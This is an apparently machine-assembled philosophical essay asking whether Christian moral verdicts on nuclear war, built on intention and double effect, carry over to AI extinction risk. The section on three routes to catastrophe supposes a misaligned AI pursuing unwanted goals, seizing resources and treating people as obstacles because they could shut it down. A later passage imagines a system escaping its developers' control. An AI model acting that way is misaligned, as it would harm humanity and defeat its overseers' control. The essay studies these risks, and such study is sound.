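# Intended Killing and Unintended Catastrophe: Does Nuclear Ethics Apply to AI Extinction Risk?

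## Why intention mattered in nuclear ethics, and what AI changes

Christian moral theology condemned the nuclear bombing of cities, and much of the practice of threatening it, chiefly because both involve an intention to kill people who are not fighting. Advanced artificial intelligence could kill as many people, or far more, without anyone intending to kill. A commander who orders a city destroyed to force its government to surrender needs the inhabitants to die, because the plan would fail if they had all left the night before. If a laboratory causes human extinction by building an AI system it cannot control, its plan to make a working product does not require anyone's death, and its own staff die too.

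AI extinction risk is often compared to nuclear war. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, quotes a public statement in which leading scientists and AI executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That statement compares the size of the dangers. Whether the moral verdict on nuclear war also applies to AI is a separate question, because that verdict depended heavily on what the people responsible meant to do.

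### The rule against killing the innocent

The rule of noncombatant immunity forbids any deliberate attack on people who take no part in fighting. One of its best-known modern defences is Elizabeth Anscombe's pamphlet *Mr. Truman’s Degree*. Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher at Oxford, published it after she failed to stop the university's 1956 proposal to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the American president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Anscombe (1956) wrote that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends "is always murder". She considered the bombings a clear case because the Allies killed the inhabitants of two cities to make Japan surrender.

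Anscombe agreed that, given the Allies' aims, the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives, since the alternative was an invasion. She thought those aims were part of the trouble, because the Allies had insisted on unconditional surrender and paid little attention to Japanese attempts to negotiate. But her case did not depend on that history. As Tollefsen (2022) explains in *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence*, Anscombe held that morality rules out murder altogether, rather than treating it as a very bad option to weigh against other bad options.

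Anscombe counted people as innocent if they were "not harming", regardless of their personal guilt. A conscript who hates the war is harming, and so is a soldier asleep in camp, because of his role, but he becomes innocent again once he surrenders. Workers who supply the troops with weapons are also harming, but a farmer whose wheat the troops may eat is not. In a later essay, *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) extended the point to everyone who merely keeps a country alive by growing crops or making clothes, even if their existence gets in the attacker's way. She did not oppose all killing in war. She thought pacifism was false and also harmful, because it teaches people to see no difference between killing soldiers and killing children, and people who no longer see that difference set themselves no limits once a war begins.

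Nine years after the pamphlet, the world's Catholic bishops reached a similar judgment at the Second Vatican Council. In section 80 of *Gaudium et spes* (1965), the Council's document on the Church in the modern world, they condemned any act of war "aimed indiscriminately at the destruction of entire cities" or of wide areas together with their people as "a crime against God and man himself". The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the Church's official summary of its teaching, repeats the sentence almost word for word.

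The wording covers more than a wish to kill civilians. An attack is indiscriminate when the attacker treats a whole city as the target and does not try to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Anscombe had already argued that someone who can destroy his objective only by targeting something that includes large numbers of innocent people cannot call their deaths accidental. Both she and the bishops were describing an attack, in which somebody picks a target and aims at it. Catholic writers later extended this reasoning from attacks to threats, on the ground that a sincere nuclear deterrent contains a conditional intention to kill civilians.

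### Intending a death and foreseeing one

Even a careful war kills bystanders, so a rule against ever causing an innocent death would forbid nearly all fighting. The tradition avoids this result by distinguishing the effects an agent intends, as a goal or as a means, from side effects, which the agent does not intend even if they are certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the usual example of a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, and a tactical bomber, who destroys a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both may kill the same number of people with the same certainty, but on the traditional view the terror bombing is forbidden and the tactical bombing may be permissible.

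Anscombe argued in 1961 that the distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it matters, even though the victim dies either way, because without it no act could be absolutely forbidden. Suppose an innocent person will die unless you do something wicked. If you are as responsible for what you foresee as for what you do, then refusing makes you that person's murderer, and you can only weigh one evil against another. An absolute prohibition is therefore possible only if a person who obeys it is not responsible for everything that follows from obeying it.

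Anscombe also thought Catholics had abused the distinction for three centuries by treating intention as a private mental act that a person can produce at will by telling himself what he means to do. Some seventeenth-century moralists had argued in this way that a servant may hold the ladder for his criminal master as long as he only wants to keep his job. A Catholic boy Anscombe knew had a schoolmaster who similarly explained the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by saying that the inhabitants just happened to be in the way of the bombs. She replied that nobody can choose a means without intending it, because what a person intends depends on how the plan is supposed to work, however reluctant he feels about it.

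Anscombe was not writing about AI, but her test is easy to apply to it, and it can count for or against a laboratory's managers. They could not clear themselves by announcing good intentions if their plan used somebody's death as a means. Ordinarily it does not. They can get the product, the revenue and the scientific credit without anyone dying, and are more likely to get them that way.

That does not settle whether the managers are innocent. Anscombe wrote in the Truman pamphlet that bombing dockyards and munitions factories "as carefully as you can" is not murder, though innocent people are certain to die. But she immediately added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder". Her example came from a Dutch correspondent, who told her that British aircraft had bombed the dykes of Zeeland to trap some retreating German troops and had drowned hundreds of local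 people who had no way out. Anscombe thought the complaint had some merit. She did not specify how much carelessness turns a side effect into murder, and that unanswered question is a large part of the problem for AI.

### The four conditions of double effect

Theologians turned the distinction between intended effects and side effects into a rule, the doctrine of double effect. They usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence in the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, 64.7). Augustine had earlier held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which is intended. A man who kills an attacker in self-defence intends to save himself, and the attacker's death is a side effect. This is permissible, but he does wrong if he uses more force than he needs, even if his intention is good.

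It is unclear whether Aquinas was stating a general principle there. Connell, in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* entry *Double Effect, Principle of*, says only that he may have been, and notes the difficulty that in self-defence the attacker's death seems to be what saves the defender. Theologians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries did most of the work of developing the principle, and Connell gives the Jesuit Jean Pierre Gury the most credit for showing how it applies across all of moral theology. In its standard form, the principle permits an act with a good and a bad effect if the act meets four conditions.

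1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent does not intend the bad effect. If the good effect were available without the bad one, the agent would have to take it that way.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionate reason, a good serious enough to justify accepting the bad effect.

One of Connell's everyday examples, a doctor who treats patients with a contagious disease, meets all four conditions. Treating the sick is a good act. She does not want to catch the disease and takes what precautions she can. Her patients recover because of the treatment, and her falling ill would not help them. The good she does is large enough to justify the risk. (Textbooks often use a dying patient on morphine instead, but the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that this case rests on a mistaken belief that opioids given for pain tend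 to hasten death.) Connell's other examples are a test pilot and a policeman facing an armed criminal, and in all three, the person who chooses to take the risk also bears it. A bomber crew and an AI developer both put most of the risk on people who had no say.

The third condition is absolute, while the fourth requires weighing harm against benefit. Connell applies both to air raids. A raid meant to kill many civilians so that the enemy loses heart and seeks peace fails the third condition, because good results never make a bad means acceptable. A raid on an important military target fails the fourth if it kills too many civilians for what it gains. Connell says that harm to society generally weighs more than harm to one person, and that a certain effect deserves more consideration than a probable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a requirement to look for less harmful alternatives, and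 cites Michael Walzer's argument that people who cause such harm must accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it.

The doctrine can condemn an act even if nobody intended harm, but only after weighing the act's harms against its benefits, and a developer can always dispute how they were weighed.

### From murder to accident

Between killing on purpose and killing through sheer bad luck there are two other grades of fault. Driving supplies an example of each.

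- Intention: a driver steers at a pedestrian in order to kill him.
- Recklessness, which is knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk: a driver speeds over a crosswalk, aware that someone may be on it, to get to a meeting on time.
- Negligence, which is failing to notice or guard against a risk one should have noticed: a driver sets off with worn brakes he never thought to check.
- Blameless accident: a sober driver in a sound car, within the speed limit, hits someone who stumbles off the kerb.

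Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and double effect similarly requires a proportionate reason for causing foreseen harm. An ambulance driver who carefully runs a red light to reach a dying patient knowingly takes a risk, but we do not call her reckless, because she has a proportionate reason. A laboratory that knows its system may be dangerous must defend itself by showing that it has such a reason too.

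The example of the speeding driver comes from the philosopher Stefan Riedener, who applies Aquinas's ethics to human extinction. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) concedes that intending extinction may well be worse than foreseeing it. But he holds that good intentions do not generally make it permissible, and he lists AI among the technologies whose risks we must take care to reduce. He can draw on Aquinas, who held that a person who kills through lack of due care is in a sense guilty of homicide. However, the scale ranks kinds of fault and does not account for the amount of harm. In everyday moral judgment, we have little practice comparing the deliberate murder of one person with a reckless act that kills everybody.

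### Three routes on which nobody aims at mass death

Some AI catastrophes would raise no new ethical question. A terrorist or government that used AI to wipe out a population would intend the deaths, and the act would violate noncombatant immunity just as killing the same people with a nuclear bomb would. In January 2025, a Vatican note on artificial intelligence called misuse by people with malicious intentions a more immediate and pressing concern than the technology's "theoretical risks."

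Critch and Russell classify possible harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Their decision tree ends in six types. In two of them, weaponization by criminals and weaponization by states, the creators mean to do harm. In the other four, no unified group of creators means to do harm. Responsibility is too diffuse for anyone to be primarily accountable, or the technology has a bigger effect than its makers expected, or a worse one, or they foresee harm and let it happen as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence, which Critch and Russell call "willful indifference".

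Published accounts of AI risk also differ on whether the harm is intentional. *The AI risk repository* (2024) is a database that records who or what causes each risk and whether the source presents it as intentional. Its entries on misuse consistently describe something humans do on purpose, but many other categories are mixed. For risks from interactions among many AI systems, no single combination of cause and intent accounts for more than about a third of the entries.

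Three routes matter most for comparison with nuclear war. One is careless development, in which a company releases a system it has not tested properly, or a research prototype escapes from the laboratory and does far more than anyone expected. Whether the people in charge were reckless or negligent depends on what they knew. If they had been told of the danger and went ahead without a good enough reason, they were reckless.

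Competition can lead to catastrophe even when every participant is fairly careful. Critch and Russell tell a story in which companies adopt software that manages staff better than human managers do. Firms that keep human workers fall behind on price and speed, and either fail or automate too. The automated firms prefer to trade with one another because slower partners delay them, and eventually a group of them in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing can run with no human input. For a while, people live better than before. But the firms pursue a blend of profit, size and market share that their software learned by imitating business leaders, and nothing in that goal protects human life once the firms no longer need people. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on these firms too much to switch them off, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin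 to run short. No one in the story decides that humanity should die, and it is hard to identify anyone who made the decisive mistake.

The remaining route is a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not want. Critch and Russell note that most research on extinction from AI had concentrated on this case, and that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about "the purpose put into the machine". A system with the wrong goal and enough ability might take resources that people need to live, or treat people as obstacles because they could shut it down. Such a system would, in a sense, aim at deaths as a means to its own ends. The Vatican note, however, holds that only a human person can be morally responsible. On that view, the system cannot be guilty, and the inquiry returns to the people who built it, who did not want what it did.

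The routes overlap in practice. Competition gives a laboratory reasons to skimp on testing, and a laboratory that tests less is more likely to release a misaligned system.

### Does the verdict carry over?

Church authorities have linked nuclear weapons and AI without saying how far the moral reasoning about one applies to the other. The Vatican note of 2025 mentions the fear that AI poses an "existential risk" and then repeats the call in *Gaudium et spes* to look at war with an entirely new attitude. But the passage is about warfare, and it raises the risk to humanity while discussing weapons that kill autonomously. In May 2026 Leo XIV (2026), in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. He said that AI now needs to be "disarmed" in a similar sense, because every great technical power needs moral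 discernment and public control. That reason holds whether or not anyone intends to kill, but it is much broader than the judgment on Hiroshima and would also apply to technologies such as power stations.

Few authors have argued step by step whether the moral verdict on nuclear war carries over to AI, but there are three possible answers. If nuclear war was absolutely wrong because it aimed at killing the innocent, the verdict does not apply where nobody has that aim, and AI developers need only meet the ordinary standards of due care and proportionate reason. If the verdict rested on something the two cases share, such as exposing whole populations to a destructive power that nobody can control, it applies to AI unchanged. The third possibility is that a modified verdict applies. Risking everyone's life would still be gravely wrong for other reasons, perhaps as wrong as murder, but how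 wrong it is would depend on the circumstances, which was not true of the original verdict.

The choice among these matters in practice. Anscombe called the absolute prohibitions the "bedrock" of Christian ethics, and said that beyond them lies a large area where justice is "determined partly by a prudent weighing up of consequences". There, a laboratory may cite the diseases its system could cure or the poverty it could end, and someone has to weigh those benefits against the danger. Truman's defenders cited the lives he had saved. Anscombe agreed that he had probably saved them, but this did not change her verdict.

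## The view that the nuclear prohibition depends on intention

The simplest view is that the nuclear verdict does not apply to AI. On this view, moralists could condemn nuclear deterrence absolutely only because it involved an intention to murder, which AI developers ordinarily do not have.

The best evidence for this view comes from the deterrent's strictest opponents. Germain Grisez, an American Catholic moral theologian, wanted the United States to dismantle its nuclear forces at once, whatever the Soviet Union did. In *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, Grisez (1982) wrote that the problem was "the precise intent to kill" in the American threat, not that the weapons kill, that they are nuclear or that their purpose is to deter. He treated the danger of catastrophe as a separate matter. He said every thinking person agrees that both keeping the deterrent and abandoning it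 would be risky, and he did not count that as a moral criticism.

In a lecture from about the same time, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, Grisez said that a father may threaten to shoot a kidnapper, because he may shoot him if he has to. He also said that a nuclear weapon might legitimately be used to destroy an invading fleet. His argument supports an absolute ban only where there is an intent to kill innocent people.

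### The argument against the deterrent

Grisez developed his case at book length with the lawyer John Finnis and the philosopher Joseph Boyle in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). The argument has five premises.

1. It is always wrong to choose to kill innocent people.
2. The deterrent is a threat to kill innocent people.
3. The threat is sincere, so the nation that makes it has a conditional intention to carry it out.
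4. If an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend it, even on a condition that may never arise.
5. No good result, such as peace or freedom, can justify an act that is always wrong.

The conclusion is that the nation must give up the deterrent immediately, without waiting for its enemy to do the same.

Grisez based the ban on killing on the argument that human life is good in itself and that a person who chooses to kill has closed his will to that good. He limited the premise to innocent people so that he would not have to settle the cases of soldiers and criminals, but his own view was stricter. According to *Governmental Killing*, a page about his work, he had decided by 1964 that every intentional killing of a human being is wrong.

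Grisez and Finnis drew on the official record to show that the deterrent threatened innocent people. Grisez cited the American standard of "unacceptable damage", for example the deaths of twenty million Soviet citizens. Finnis, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Christian Vocation*, distinguished two threats in American policy: the city swap, in which the West would destroy a Soviet city in return for one of its own, and final retaliation, an attack on Soviet society as a whole after the West had lost everything. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, told Congress in 1979 that cities could not be left off the target list. Ronald Reagan described the policy in 1985 as a threat that "if they kill our people, we'll kill theirs".

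Defenders of deterrence could accept all this and point out that nobody wanted to fire the missiles, and that the purpose of the threat was to avoid carrying it out. The three authors answered with a bank robber who takes a hostage. As the philosopher Hanink summarises the case in *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, the robber does not want to kill the hostage and expects that he will not need to, because the guards will hold back. He has still resolved to kill if they attack. Grisez thought such a person was already morally a murderer, because the condition limits only whether he acts on his willingness to kill, not the willingness itself. The authors' general rule was that "one may not intend what one may not do", because an intention shapes the person who forms it, whatever happens afterwards.

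They accepted that obeying the rule could have grave consequences. Grisez had no doubt that the Soviet Union would reduce a disarmed West to puppet status, and he called Soviet domination of the world a frightful evil, but his slogan was "Better anything than mortal sin". They even held that the West had a duty to defend itself. But a person can have a serious duty and no permissible way to fulfil it. For example, doctors ought to save patients whose kidneys are failing, but they may not do so by taking kidneys from people who need them.

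### Bluffing, military targets and the lesser evil

A nation that was only bluffing would have no intention to kill. Grisez allowed that Reagan might secretly have decided never to fire, and said this would be to his credit, but he thought the public commitment would remain. Finnis went further, arguing that most of the people involved logically cannot be bluffing. A bluffer threatens something that he will decline to do when the time comes. The legislators who fund the missiles and the workers who build them will have nothing to decline, because they are already contributing to the announced plan to destroy cities.

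Perhaps a nation could keep its weapons without deciding whether to use them. A reviewer of the book in The New York Review of Books noted the argument that the missiles deter simply by existing, whatever their owners intend. Grisez replied that the United States had already made an explicit threat, and that anyone who proposed an innocent deterrent had to explain how to replace the existing one with it. An innocent deterrent would have to threaten only what a nation could do in a just war, and he doubted that the United States could ever build one.

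Targeting military sites seemed to be another way to avoid the prohibition, and American officials assured the Catholic bishops that they did not target civilians "as such". Grisez thought the aiming point irrelevant. He argued that the Soviet leaders are deterred by the prospect of losing millions of people, so those deaths are part of the plan even if every warhead is aimed at a barracks. Finnis made a similar point about Hiroshima, where the aiming point was beside an army camp. He said the Americans were trying to shock Japan out of the war by mass destruction, and the deaths of soldiers and children served that purpose in the same way. He added that by the time of final retaliation the war would already be lost, so there would be no combatants left to aim at.

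A state might sincerely threaten only enemy forces, so that civilian deaths would be side effects. In Hanink's account, the authors answered that this would not work, because once a nuclear exchange had begun, only a threat to reply in kind could protect a nation's own cities. They also cited official estimates that a major American attack on Soviet military and economic targets would promptly kill between 55 and 110 million people. These objections concern effectiveness and scale. If the deaths are side effects, the charge of murder no longer applies, which matters a great deal for AI.

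Other Catholics admitted that the deterrent was evil but proposed to tolerate it until both sides disarmed. Grisez replied that theologians had used "toleration" for permitting someone else's wrongdoing, as when a government that protects religious liberty puts up with religions it considers false. Nobody can tolerate his own wrongdoing in this sense, because he chooses it.

He also rejected the claim that the deterrent was the lesser of two evils. He argued that there is no common scale for comparing a choice to kill millions with the results of disarming, so people who say they have weighed the two have really chosen first and called their choice the lesser evil afterwards. Hanink shows how easily someone who dwells on accidents, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear winter can conclude instead that disarmament is the lesser evil. The political philosopher Michael Walzer held that a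 nation may break the rule in an extreme emergency, such as the one Britain faced against the Nazis. The New York Review's critic found this "immensely persuasive", but saw that it still lets consequences decide, so it fails if the authors' case against judging by consequences succeeds.

The Jesuit theologian Richard McCormick, whom Grisez had criticised by name, answered that Grisez's arguments "bite back". A nation that fights in self-defence has to decide that its political freedom is worth the lives the war will cost. McCormick asked, in effect, how Grisez could approve of any war if nobody can compare freedom with lives. Grisez had tried to avoid this difficulty by asking instead whether the war was fair to everyone likely to suffer. It is hard to see how leaders could apply that test without comparing freedom with lives at some point. But McCormick's objection concerns wars in which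 civilian deaths are side effects, so it does not affect the ban on choosing to kill the innocent.

### Kavka's paradox

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, so an act's wrongness doesn't prove that intending it is wrong. He imagined a nation that can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by really intending to retaliate against innocent people, because spies would discover a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and far more people would live if the nation formed it. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would plainly be wrong, because it would kill millions for nothing.

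An intention normally matters because it leads to the act. In Kavka's case, the intention to retaliate matters mainly because the enemy knows about it, which has a good effect whether or not anyone retaliates. He illustrated the difference between reasons to intend and reasons to act with an offer of a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money is paid in the morning, so you have an excellent reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you have no reason to drink.

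Kavka also thought that comparisons with armed robbers prove little, because robbers threaten people for bad ends. If the victim had stolen the money from the gunman, and the gunman needed it back to pay for an operation to save his child's life, it would be much less clear that threatening to shoot was wrong.

Grisez and his co-authors would reject the assumption behind this argument, that consequences should decide when enough is at stake and the risk of having to do something inherently evil is small. Kavka said that this assumption left room for absolute prohibitions, but he meant prohibitions on acts, whereas Grisez and the others believed that a person does wrong as soon as he resolves to kill. Kavka did concede that there is something wrong with the intention itself and with the character of anyone who has it, and he thought that a good and rational person could not form it without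 first corrupting himself. He also admitted that nobody knows whether real deterrence fits his description, since it might work without an immoral intention. His paradox gives a reason to doubt that the ban on murderous intentions is absolute, but no reason to extend the ban to people who do not have such intentions.

### Whether the wrong was the intention or the risk

The philosopher Jeff McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but thought that Catholics and others opposed it for the wrong reason. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) called their reasoning the "Deontologist's Argument" and argued that it faces a dilemma. If the ban on conditionally intending to kill is not absolute, a defender of deterrence can claim that peace and freedom outweigh it. If it is absolute, then maintaining a deterrent that nobody ever uses is as wrong as burning cities, which McMahan considered absurd.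 He doubted that even the argument's supporters believed this. The American bishops had condemned the intention to kill innocent people as part of deterrence, yet they conditionally accepted deterrence itself, which they would never have done for the burning of cities.

He then imagined two countries facing the same nuclear enemy. The leaders of Sinceria firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have read the Deontologist's Argument and have deliberately not decided whether to retaliate, though they know that they might well fire if attacked. Incertia's enemy senses the hesitation and is more likely to attack. Incertia is therefore more likely than Sinceria to end up using its weapons, but the argument implies that only Sinceria is in the wrong.

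McMahan inferred that deterrence is wrong because it risks the deliberate use of nuclear weapons. He proposed replacing the old rule with the principle that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something that would be wrong, or to support a policy that carries such a risk. A violent man who buys a gun takes this kind of risk. The new rule is not absolute, and how much it forbids depends partly on how great the risk is.

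In *Nuclear Intentions*, Gerald Dworkin (1985) answered the charge of absurdity well by pointing out that two acts can both be unjustifiable without being equally bad. Firing a pistol at a baby when five of the six chambers are loaded is better than doing so when all six are, but nobody may do either. The charge of inconsistency does not apply to Grisez, who demanded immediate disarmament and criticised bishops who did not. The case of Incertia is harder to answer. Grisez could say that leaders who leave open whether they will commit mass murder are also at fault, and that seems right. But their fault is that they accept a risk, which is what McMahan said was wrong with deterrence.

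Dworkin thought that intention mattered independently of risk, and he compared two imaginary machines to show it. Each can turn back half of the missiles fired at a country. The first, which he borrowed from Kavka, sends them to targets its owner has chosen, in this case the enemy's cities. The second returns them to their launch sites, many of which happen to be near cities. Both machines may put the same number of civilians in the same danger. Dworkin asked what each owner would have to do if the civilians became safer. If the enemy dispersed its urban population, the first owner would have to find new ways to threaten those people, because his plan works by endangering them. The second owner would not need to change anything if the enemy moved its missiles far from its cities.

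Kavka replied that the first owner may be a worse person without acting impermissibly. He said that if dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window even though it could injure people passing by. That example seems to help Dworkin, because your safety does not depend on anyone walking past. In that respect you are like the man whose machine bounces missiles back.

Dworkin also believed that making someone the target of intended harm is a special wrong. We accept road deaths for the sake of driving, but we would not accept an institution that killed the same number of people on purpose to secure its benefits. Kavka answered that we accept the private family, even though parents deliberately injure thousands of children every year. However, families do not produce their benefits through this violence, whereas nuclear deterrence works by threatening civilians.

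### Johnson's criticism of the absolute rule

James Turner Johnson, who has written several books on the just war tradition, thought the argument was compelling within its own framework but wrong. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, he objected that it merged two different principles. One is the biblical command not to slay "the innocent and righteous", which is religious and absolute, and the other is noncombatant immunity, which developed over centuries, partly for practical, nonreligious reasons. The two overlap, but Johnson questioned whether Western teaching on war had ever treated noncombatant immunity as absolute. He also objected that the argument stretched the idea of intention to cover what an attacker merely knows. Johnson saw a significant moral difference between aiming at civilians and aiming at a base in Moscow knowing that civilians nearby will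 probably die.

The history weakens the case for the ban less than Johnson supposed, because Grisez derived the ban from the value of life and could have defended it even if no army had ever observed it. Johnson's point about intention is stronger when applied to an actual attack on a military base than to the deterrent, where the authors did not rely on knowledge alone but said that the threatened deaths were what deterred.

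Both criticisms matter for AI. If the rule was never absolute, it can't give an absolute verdict on AI. If knowing that people will die were enough for intending their deaths, a developer who knew his system would kill could be a murderer without wanting or needing anyone to die, a conclusion that Johnson's narrower idea of intention rules out.

### Putting an AI developer in the state's place

These writers all had missiles in mind, and what follows applies their reasoning to a case they did not discuss. Suppose a company is training an AI system more capable than any before it. Its managers believe there is a one in fifty chance that the system will escape their control and kill everyone, but they continue because they expect large profits and great medical advances.

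Like a government, the managers may not choose to kill innocent people, and no medical advance would excuse them if they did. But the company endangers people without threatening them, so the premise that the deterrent is a threat to kill has no counterpart here. The deterring state gets what it wants because Soviet leaders fear for their population, whereas the danger is no part of why customers buy the company's product. Dworkin's question leads to the same conclusion. The managers would be delighted to learn that their system could never hurt anyone, while a government that learned this about its missiles would have to replace them.

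The company's managers also lack the state's conditional intention. The state is committed to destroying its enemy's cities if attacked, whereas the managers only believe that people will die if things go badly and have no resolve to bring that about. Even Grisez's broadest account of intention does not cover them. He held that destruction which looks like a side effect is still part of what a person does if his purpose requires it, and the company's purpose does not require anyone's death.

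An AI system could itself set out to kill, which might seem to make a difference. Kavka considered a machine that retaliates automatically, and observed that the machine has no intentions and that its builder intends at most to risk starting a physical process that may end in killing. He held that whether this is wrong depends on whether the risk is justified. Dworkin judged such machines more harshly because their builders need the threatened deaths in order to deter. An AI company does not need such deaths, so his reason does not apply to it.

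McMahan's replacement rule does not fit the company exactly either. Kavka distinguished "deliberately risking killing" from "risking deliberately killing". A man who drives a sick friend to hospital at a dangerous speed does the former, and a mild young man who joins a violent gang does the latter. McMahan was worried about the second kind of risk, that a government might one day choose to commit genocide. The managers are more like the driver, though their excuse is much weaker and they endanger everyone in the world. To cover them, the rule would have to forbid risking an unintended disaster as well as a deliberate crime.

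The absolute verdict would still hold if a government connected an AI system to its weapons and threatened to let it destroy an enemy's population, because every premise would be true. The reasoning above also does not excuse a developer who would welcome the replacement of humanity and was working towards it.

### What the developer still owes

Without an absolute prohibition, the managers may still be wrong to continue, but a critic has to show that this particular risk is unjustified. Grisez, by contrast, could tell the United States to disarm without estimating any probabilities.

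The rule that one may not intend what one may not do applies to other wrongs besides murder. Suppose releasing the system untested would be reckless, and the managers resolve to do it if a rival gets ahead. They have already done wrong, even if the rival never gets ahead and they test the system as planned. They cannot excuse themselves by saying they hoped they would not have to do it, since the bank robber can say the same.

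Grisez's theory does not allow them a simple calculation either. A manager who argues that the expected cures outweigh a two per cent chance of extinction is comparing goods that Grisez thought nobody could compare. Grisez also held that even a public authority may cause a death only as the side effect of an act meant to prevent a grave evil. He was writing about killing by governments, and applying the remark to every fatal risk would forbid building roads. Still, it shows that he thought saying a death was unintended could excuse little.

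Dworkin would ask the managers to justify themselves to the people they put at risk. He doubted that the United States could do this for Soviet civilians. It would have to show that they gained more from American deterrence than they stood to lose by it, and even then it would be imposing a risk on foreigners against their will on the grounds that it was good for them. An AI company would owe such a justification to people in every country, most of whom have never heard of it. Kavka thought the requirement too strict, because it would rule out quarantines and private cars, which do not benefit everyone they burden. But his defense of shifting risks onto others concerned cases where the benefits outweigh the burdens overall and actual harm is highly unlikely. The managers would have to show both, and they could not show the second, because a one-in-fifty chance of killing everyone is too high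 to count as highly unlikely.

Dworkin was also unsure how far the absence of intention could excuse even the man with the bounce-back machine. He asked, but did not answer, whether the man could permissibly turn back a missile aimed at a town of 80,000 people if it had come from a city of eight million. The man would not intend to kill anyone in the city, and he would be saving his own people from an unjust attack. The managers have no incoming missile to turn back, and they are endangering about a thousand times as many people as live in that city.

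## The view that double effect decides the case

Someone who accepts that AI developers do not intend to kill anyone can still think that Christian ethics settles, through the doctrine of double effect, whether a company may train a powerful AI system. On this view, training has a good aim and a feared side effect. Moralists developed the doctrine for people in roughly this position, who want something good and can see that it may kill. But writers on nuclear weapons spent decades applying it to a danger of similar size, and they could not agree on what it allowed.

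### Ramsey's deterrent

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, used double effect to defend nuclear deterrence. He was as strict as Anscombe about deliberate killing. Pavlischek (2010), writing in The New Atlantis, quotes his 1968 remark that "one does not calculate a prudent number of babies to be murdered", whatever good might come of it. But Ramsey said that a commander may and must calculate how many people will die as an unavoidable side effect of attacking enemy forces. According to Political Theology's *The Nuclear Revolution and the Bellum Contra Bellum Justum*, he accepted that an attacker could in theory level a city and kill its inhabitants without doing wrong, as long as the attacker was aiming at a legitimate military target and the deaths were incidental.

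His deterrent relied on such deaths. The United States would aim only at military targets, but its nuclear strikes would kill so many people nearby that no enemy would risk provoking an attack. Americans could honestly say they were not planning to kill civilians and were only pointing out what even a justly fought nuclear war would do.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) thought this argument stretched the doctrine until little was left of it. The expected deaths would deter an enemy only if they were far out of proportion to the value of any missile base. Ramsey replied that a threat to do something disproportionate can itself be proportionate, because the attack would gain only a missile base whereas the threat protects world peace. Walzer conceded that this might be right, but objected that it put no limit on the number of people a government could threaten to kill, provided the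 deaths would be collateral. Ramsey also argued that if collateral deaths did not frighten the enemy enough, the mere possession of weapons that could destroy cities might, and if that failed too, a government could cultivate the appearance of being ready to destroy them. Walzer doubted that these differences mattered much morally.

His main objection was that Ramsey relied on the deaths he said he did not intend. Grisez made the same objection to relying on military targets. This seems right, and it shows that an attack and the threat of it can differ morally. The deaths around a missile base may be a side effect of attacking it, but they are not a side effect of a threat that works only because people live there. An AI company would be in Ramsey's position only if it benefited from the danger itself, for example by frightening a government into concessions.

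### Quinlan, Wicker and the honest description of an act

Michael Quinlan, a Catholic who became the most senior official in Britain's Ministry of Defence, needed double effect for a different reason. In *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Quinlan (1987) said that each of three possible positions faced a difficulty that would normally be conclusive. If both using and possessing nuclear weapons are always wrong, the unscrupulous will have a monopoly on them for the rest of history. If possessing them is permissible but using them never is, as the American bishops appeared to believe, it is hard to see how they can deter anyone. If using them is sometimes permissible, defenders of that position must explain how such destruction could be discriminate and proportionate. Since one of the three had to be right, Quinlan chose the last as the least bad. He therefore needed double effect to show that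 a government could use a nuclear weapon without murdering people.

Quinlan defined murder narrowly. In his last book, quoted in Wicker's *On Nuclear Deterrence* (2012), he wrote that a deliberate attack on noncombatants is one in which the harm to them is "positively desired and purposed". Brian Wicker, a Catholic peace campaigner who had corresponded with him, replied that what matters is whether the attacker intends the deaths, not whether he desires them.

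Wicker (2009) had already tried to show this in *Double Effect*, with an example that Quinlan had suggested. A driver on a motorway kills some flies on the windscreen, and their deaths are only a side effect of driving. But if Fred, an entomologist, has asked the driver to collect flies for his research, killing flies becomes part of what the driver is doing. Suppose also that the law protects bees, and that nobody can drive down this road without hitting some. Wicker argued that the driver cannot say that he is killing the flies intentionally but the bees only incidentally, as if he could choose to direct his intention at one insect and not another. On Wicker's view, he is collecting flies by a method that kills bees. In the same way, Wicker thought, an order to explode a nuclear weapon at the Soviet naval headquarters near Murmansk is an order to kill the families living around it.

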